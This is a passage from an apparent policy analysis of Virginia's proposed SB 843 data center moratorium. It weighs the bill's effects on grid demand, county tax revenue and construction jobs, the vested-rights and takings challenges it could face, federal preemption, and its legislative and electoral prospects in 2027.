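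For newer projects, a pause would affect power demand even later. A developer entering Dominion's queue in July 2027 would need up to a year for the engineering study, up to six months to sign a construction letter, and then about three years for equipment. The project would not use power until around the end of 2031. Stopping it in 2027 would therefore not reduce demand on the grid during the pause, but could do so in the 2030s.

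SB 843 could relieve the grid sooner by blocking dedicated power lines for projects that already have local approval. But this would hurt the companies that are furthest along and have spent the most.

The better argument for acting in 2027 is that it could affect what Dominion builds for the 2030s. The utility's long-range plan, filed with the SCC on October 15, calls for nearly 9,000 MW of new gas plants, more than its current gas fleet in Virginia, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Dominion Talks Batteries, Plans 9 GW of Gas; Merger Nears Showdown* (2026). Dominion expects data centers to buy 51 percent of its electricity by 2035, according to Radmacher's *Virginia conservation groups launch “Pause to Protect” data center guardrail policy platform* (2026). If fewer projects join the queue, Dominion may be able to cancel or postpone some plants before it has spent much on them.

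SB 843 would not stop the gas plants directly, because they would serve all customers. The SCC would have to decide that a lower forecast justified building fewer. It might be reluctant if it expected a surge of applications in July 2030, when the pause would end. A plant takes years to build and runs for decades, so a three-year pause that only delays projects would barely change the need for it.

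Forecasts are uncertain even without a pause. Nate Benforado of the Southern Environmental Law Center says some developers pitch the same project in several states, which makes it hard to know how much capacity Virginia needs. In SWVA Today's *Legislate carefully amid data center 'frenzy,' Virginia experts say*, he warns that customers pay for things they don't need if utilities overbuild, and they risk blackouts if utilities underbuild. A pause would deter some speculative applications, but better disclosure and larger deposits could too.

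### Would data centers move to other PJM states?

Some developers would build elsewhere if Virginia imposed a moratorium. Dominion Energy says seven of its 54 data center customers accounted for 72 percent of the industry's demand in 2025. The largest companies build in many states and could put their next campus in Ohio or Indiana, both partly in PJM. Benforado's point about duplicate proposals suggests that some developers already have a second site in mind.

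Other companies need to be near customers or networks in Northern Virginia and would be more likely to wait or rent space in existing buildings. A halt would make that space scarcer and more expensive, which would help its owners. A moratorium may therefore hurt some data center owners less than others, although the industry's trade group opposes it.

Opponents of the moratorium usually reply that Virginians would help pay for these data centers wherever they were built. JLARC warned of this in 2024, but it is only partly true because the effect depends on the type of cost.

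| Cost or effect | If a data center goes to another PJM state instead |
|---|---|
| Power plant capacity | Prices can still rise in Virginia, but less if the regional grid is congested |
| Largest regional transmission lines | Virginia customers still pay a share |
| Lines that serve only Dominion's territory | Mostly avoided |
| Noise, diesel exhaust and local water use | Avoided |
| Local tax revenue | Lost |

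PJM can set a higher capacity price in an area that can't import enough power. In its July 2024 auction, the price was about $444 per megawatt-day in Dominion's territory and about $270 in most of the region. A new data center in Loudoun, unlike one in Ohio, would have added to demand in the expensive area. But prices in the next auction were the same nearly everywhere, so moving a data center to Ohio might have saved Virginians little on capacity that year.

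For the largest transmission lines, PJM divides half the cost across the region according to each area's share of peak demand. It charges the other half to the areas that benefit most from the line. If a data center went to Ohio, Ohio's share of the regional cost would grow and Virginia's would shrink a little. Virginians would still pay for part of any new line the data center required, but less than if it were built in Loudoun.

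Developers would also have fewer easy alternatives nearby than a year earlier. Prince George's County, Maryland, has paused approvals, and Pennsylvania has tightened its rules. In October 2026, four groups in North Carolina, where Dominion serves the northeast, demanded a two-year moratorium on hyperscale data centers (Moody, 2026, *Environmental, political advocates call for data center moratorium in NC*). If more states adopted restrictions, Virginia would lose fewer projects to other states.

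### What Loudoun County would lose

During a pause, Loudoun would keep taxing its existing data centers, which supplied 31 percent of the county's revenue when JLARC studied the industry.

Much of the tax revenue from data centers comes from the computers inside them. Virginia localities tax business equipment, usually on a percentage of its original price that falls each year. Suppose a county counts servers at 50 percent of their price in the first year and 10 percent in the fifth, and charges $4 per $100 of that value. A company with $100 million of new servers would pay $2 million in the first year and $400,000 in the fifth. To keep this revenue from falling, the county depends on companies regularly replacing their computers, which neither bill would prevent.

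The county would lose revenue growth that it was counting on. For example, if Loudoun collected $100 in total, including $31 from data centers, and the data center revenue kept growing by 10 percent a year, that revenue would reach about $41 after three years. If it stayed flat instead, the county would have $10 less than it expected, a tenth of its original budget. It would have to raise other taxes, cut its plans or find the money elsewhere.

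The actual loss would come more slowly, since buildings with approved site plans could still open after July 2027 and companies could still fill half-empty ones. Loudoun might not see much effect until around 2029 or 2030. The shortfall would then continue after the pause ended, because new projects take years to build.

SB 843's limits on power lines could hurt the county's budget sooner than its limits on site plans. The county collects real estate tax on an empty building, but much of the revenue comes from the computers that would go inside. If a company could not get power for a finished building, the county would have the building and its traffic without most of the taxes it expected.

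Loudoun is unusual in how much of its revenue comes from data centers. They supplied only 7 percent of Prince William County's revenue, and most counties get little or nothing from them. A moratorium would not force a rural county with no data centers to cut its existing budget, but the county could lose its best chance to pay for a school or lower its property tax. That would be a serious loss for a county with few other large taxpayers. Riley's warning about "critical tax revenue" is strongest for Loudoun today and for places that hope to follow its example.

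SB 843 would have little effect on the state's electricity tax. The tax expires on July 1, 2028, only a year after the bill would take effect, and data centers that are already running will pay nearly all of it.

### What construction workers would lose

Building and equipping data centers accounted for about four-fifths of the jobs that JLARC credited to the industry. A pause would not end these jobs immediately, since projects that already had the necessary approvals could continue.

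The greater risk is a gap between projects. Electricians, pipefitters and other tradespeople often move from one building to the next. If a campus has approved plans for two buildings but not a third, a crew could finish the second during the pause and have no third building to move to. Three years of blocked site plans could leave contractors with much less data center work around the end of the decade, even if a rush to get approvals before July 2027 kept them busy at first.

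Some workers could take jobs building power plants, hospitals, housing or factories. Others could travel to data center projects in neighboring states, but they would spend time away from home, and local contractors who depend on nearby work would not benefit. Construction would probably recover when approvals resumed in 2030, but workers would not get back the wages they had lost. Apprentices could also leave the trade during a long gap.

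Supporters of the moratorium have no complete answer to the loss of construction jobs. They can reasonably say that temporary jobs don't justify permanent power plants and lines, but this only argues that the loss is worth accepting. A shorter pause, or an exception for later buildings on approved campuses, would protect more jobs but also allow more data center growth.

### Who would have a vested right to build

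Developers would almost certainly look for ways to challenge a moratorium in court. Their first argument might rest on section 15.2-2307 of the Code of Virginia, which protects some projects from later changes to a zoning ordinance. To qualify, a landowner must have a "significant affirmative governmental act" that allows a specific project, rely on it in good faith, and spend substantial money or take on extensive obligations because of it.

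An approved site plan, a special use permit, or a rezoning for a specific use can meet the first requirement. A zoning administrator's written decision that the use is allowed can also meet it once the time to appeal or change the decision has passed.

That last item could help a company with by-right land, since zoning alone would not normally be enough. The company could ask for a written decision early in 2027 and then spend heavily on design and engineering. If the decision became final and the company met the other requirements, it would have a much better claim than a neighbor who had only bought land.

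Even so, a vested right might not exempt either company from SB 843. The statute protects a land use against a change in a zoning ordinance, while SB 843 would be a state law suspending approvals. The General Assembly can change its own statutes, and a court would probably apply the later, more specific law. A company with a rezoning would keep its right to use the land for a data center but would have to wait until 2030 for site plan approval.

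Developers would have a stronger case if lawmakers tried to cancel approvals already granted, which neither bill does. The legislature could avoid much of the litigation by stating whether projects with vested rights are exempt. But a broad exemption would weaken the moratorium, particularly if developers had several months to obtain rezonings and written decisions before it began.

### Would the state have to pay landowners?

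The other likely claim is that a three-year halt is a taking of private property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay. The closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's 2002 decision in Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency. The agency had stopped nearly all development on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a regional plan. Landowners argued that even a temporary ban on all use of their land was automatically a taking.

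The court rejected that argument 6 to 3, holding that a temporary halt does not automatically require payment and that courts should consider the circumstances. Under the test from Penn Central v. New York City (1978), courts look mainly at how much the rule costs the owner, how far it upsets the reasonable expectations behind the investment, and what kind of government action it is.

The moratorium in SB 843 would last 36 months, slightly longer than the Tahoe moratoria. The majority wrote that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism," so the state could not assume that any length would be acceptable. But SB 843 would restrict landowners much less than the Tahoe moratoria, which barred almost all building. A Virginia landowner could still build a warehouse, an office or homes if the zoning allowed it.

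The financial loss would probably be too small as well. At an annual discount rate of 8 percent, a three-year delay would reduce the present value of a developer's expected profit by about 21 percent. Courts have accepted far larger losses. In Euclid v. Ambler Realty (1926), the Supreme Court upheld a zoning ordinance that the owner said had cut its land's value by about 75 percent.

Some companies could lose much more than a fifth. A developer that borrowed to buy land at a data center price might go bankrupt before 2030 or lose its only tenant. It could bring a claim about its own property even if a challenge to the whole law failed. Virginia's constitution includes lost profits in the compensation for a taking, which would raise the cost to the state if the developer won.

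The weakest part of the state's defense might be the lack of a required plan. The Tahoe agency stopped development so it could study the lake and write rules. The terms of SB 843 listed by Potomac Local News don't require a study or new rules. If lawmakers assigned that work to specific agencies and set deadlines, the state could better explain to a judge why the halt had to last three years.

A moratorium with a fixed end date would probably survive a challenge to the law as a whole. Claims by individual owners are harder to predict, especially when the owner already has approvals or a finished building that can't get power.

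### A veto in Maine

In April 2026, Maine's legislature approved a temporary halt on data centers of 20 MW or more. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat whose party also controlled both chambers, vetoed the bill. She said she would have signed it if it had exempted a data center planned for a former paper mill in the town of Jay. Lawmakers did not override the veto.

A pause is more important in Virginia than it was in Maine, but also harder to pass. Maine had little of the data center industry to lose, while Virginia has more of it than any other state. A single exception might have settled the dispute in Maine, but Virginia has hundreds of planned projects whose owners could each ask for one. Given what happened in Maine, SB 843's patrons would probably do better to negotiate exceptions before the bill reaches the governor. Its opponents don't have to defeat the moratorium outright if they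 can make those exceptions wide enough.

### What the federal government could change

Virginia can pause zoning approvals without permission from Congress because land use is mostly a state and local matter. Federal law also generally leaves states in charge of retail electric service and the location of power plants. But federal regulators oversee interstate transmission and PJM's markets, so SB 843's provisions on grid connections are more likely to conflict with federal law than its ban on rezonings is.

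In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to consider rules for connecting users of more than 20 MW directly to the interstate transmission system. If federal rules governed such a connection, a developer could argue that those rules override a state law forbidding it. The developer would still need local approval for the building, so winning that argument would mainly help a project that already had an approved site plan.

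President Trump's efforts against state regulation of AI are a less direct threat to a moratorium. His December 2025 order called for federal legislation to override some state AI laws, but it said the legislation should not override state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. A bill that stops construction is more clearly a land-use law than an AI law. Congress could still override it, but only with a law that covered data centers.

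Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez went in the other direction in March 2026, introducing a national data center moratorium. A national pause would stop developers from moving from Virginia to another PJM state, although they could still go abroad. It would have to get through Congress and past a president who wants to speed up construction.

Senator Mark Warner and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, whose district includes Loudoun, have introduced federal legislation aimed at the data center industry, according to *Virginia’s federal lawmakers lock in on regulating data centers* (Heckt, 2026). Federal rules could help with costs that Virginia can't control, such as capacity prices. But they would not pause local approvals unless Congress included that provision, so the state would still need to decide on a moratorium.

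### The path through the two chambers

SB 843 will start in the Senate, where it could go to any of several committees. Local Government handles zoning, and Commerce and Labor handles utilities and the SCC. The bill could also go to Finance and Appropriations because of its effect on state revenue. That committee's chair, Senator Louise Lucas, said in August that she was open to a moratorium. Her support would help, but the committee replaced Senator Roem's stricter data center bill with a substitute in 2026.

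Democrats hold 21 of the Senate's 40 seats, so the patrons would need Republican help to reach a majority if they lost even one Democrat. They might get some, since Republican Senator Glen Sturtevant also called for a moratorium. Democrats from areas with large construction unions or many data centers may be harder to win over. Lieutenant Governor Ghazala Hashmi, a Democrat, can usually break a tie.

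The House has shown less interest in a pause than the Senate, although the Democrats' 64 of its 100 seats would seem to make passage easier there. Its Rules Committee disposed of HB 1515 in 2026 without a recorded vote. A new bill could go to the same committee, or to the committees on local government or on labor and commerce.

Lawmakers face the same conflict as in February 2026, when Axios' *How Virginia is trying to keep data centers off your power bill* (2026) described them as trying to sustain data center growth while keeping promises to lower costs. Dominion's October plan makes this harder because, Locke reports, it projects further increases in electric bills. A moratorium would let legislators show that they had responded, but it would be slow to affect electric bills and could cause a recession in construction sooner.

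Williamsburg Yorktown Daily expects lawmakers to debate several moratorium bills, which committees could combine. A shorter pause for data centers above 25 MW, with an exception for approved projects and a deadline for new rules, would probably attract more votes than SB 843 as filed. It would also be closer to Governor Spanberger's threshold for ending by-right approval. Environmental groups would then have to decide whether to support such a limited pause, since it could leave out most of the growth already under contract.

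Legislators could also try to enact a moratorium through the state budget, which they amend in odd-year sessions. The electricity tax and the new limits on cooling water both became law through the budget in June 2026. A budget has to pass in some form, so it gives leaders more bargaining power than a separate bill. But the governor can veto individual budget items, and a moratorium would be a larger policy change than either of those measures.

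### The veto and the 2027 elections

Spanberger has not supported a moratorium, and she rejected bans in July. That makes a veto of SB 843 likely unless lawmakers change it or she changes her mind. Even if every Democrat voted to override her veto, supporters would need three Republicans in the House and six in the Senate to reach two-thirds in each chamber.

She could instead propose amendments, such as replacing the pause with her plan to end by-right approval for large projects, or shortening it and exempting applications already filed. If lawmakers rejected her changes, she could still veto the original bill too late for an override, as Youngkin did with the site assessment bill. Supporters therefore have a reason to agree on terms with her in February rather than wait to contest her changes in April.

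All 100 House and 40 Senate seats are up for election on November 2, 2027, with party primaries in June, so legislators will vote on the bills a few months before many of them have to campaign. Data centers have already mattered in at least one state race. John McAuliff, who later sponsored the generator law, won a Republican-held House seat in 2025 after campaigning heavily on the issue. His victory gives incumbents near proposed projects a reason to be careful, though one win in a district on the edge of Northern Virginia doesn't show that a moratorium would win votes across the state.

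Spanberger will not be on the ballot, so she can veto a popular bill without facing voters, but legislators in her party would have to defend the veto. They may ask her to accept a compromise, or prefer that a committee stop the bill before it reaches her.

If every moratorium bill fails, supporters can make a moratorium an issue in the 2027 legislative campaigns and try again when the new legislature meets in January 2028. By then, localities will have had another year to approve projects, and developers will have had more than a year since SB 843's release to protect themselves against a pause. If the bill passes, the legislators elected in 2027 will decide what rules to write during the pause. They could also shorten or repeal it, since no General Assembly can bind the next one.
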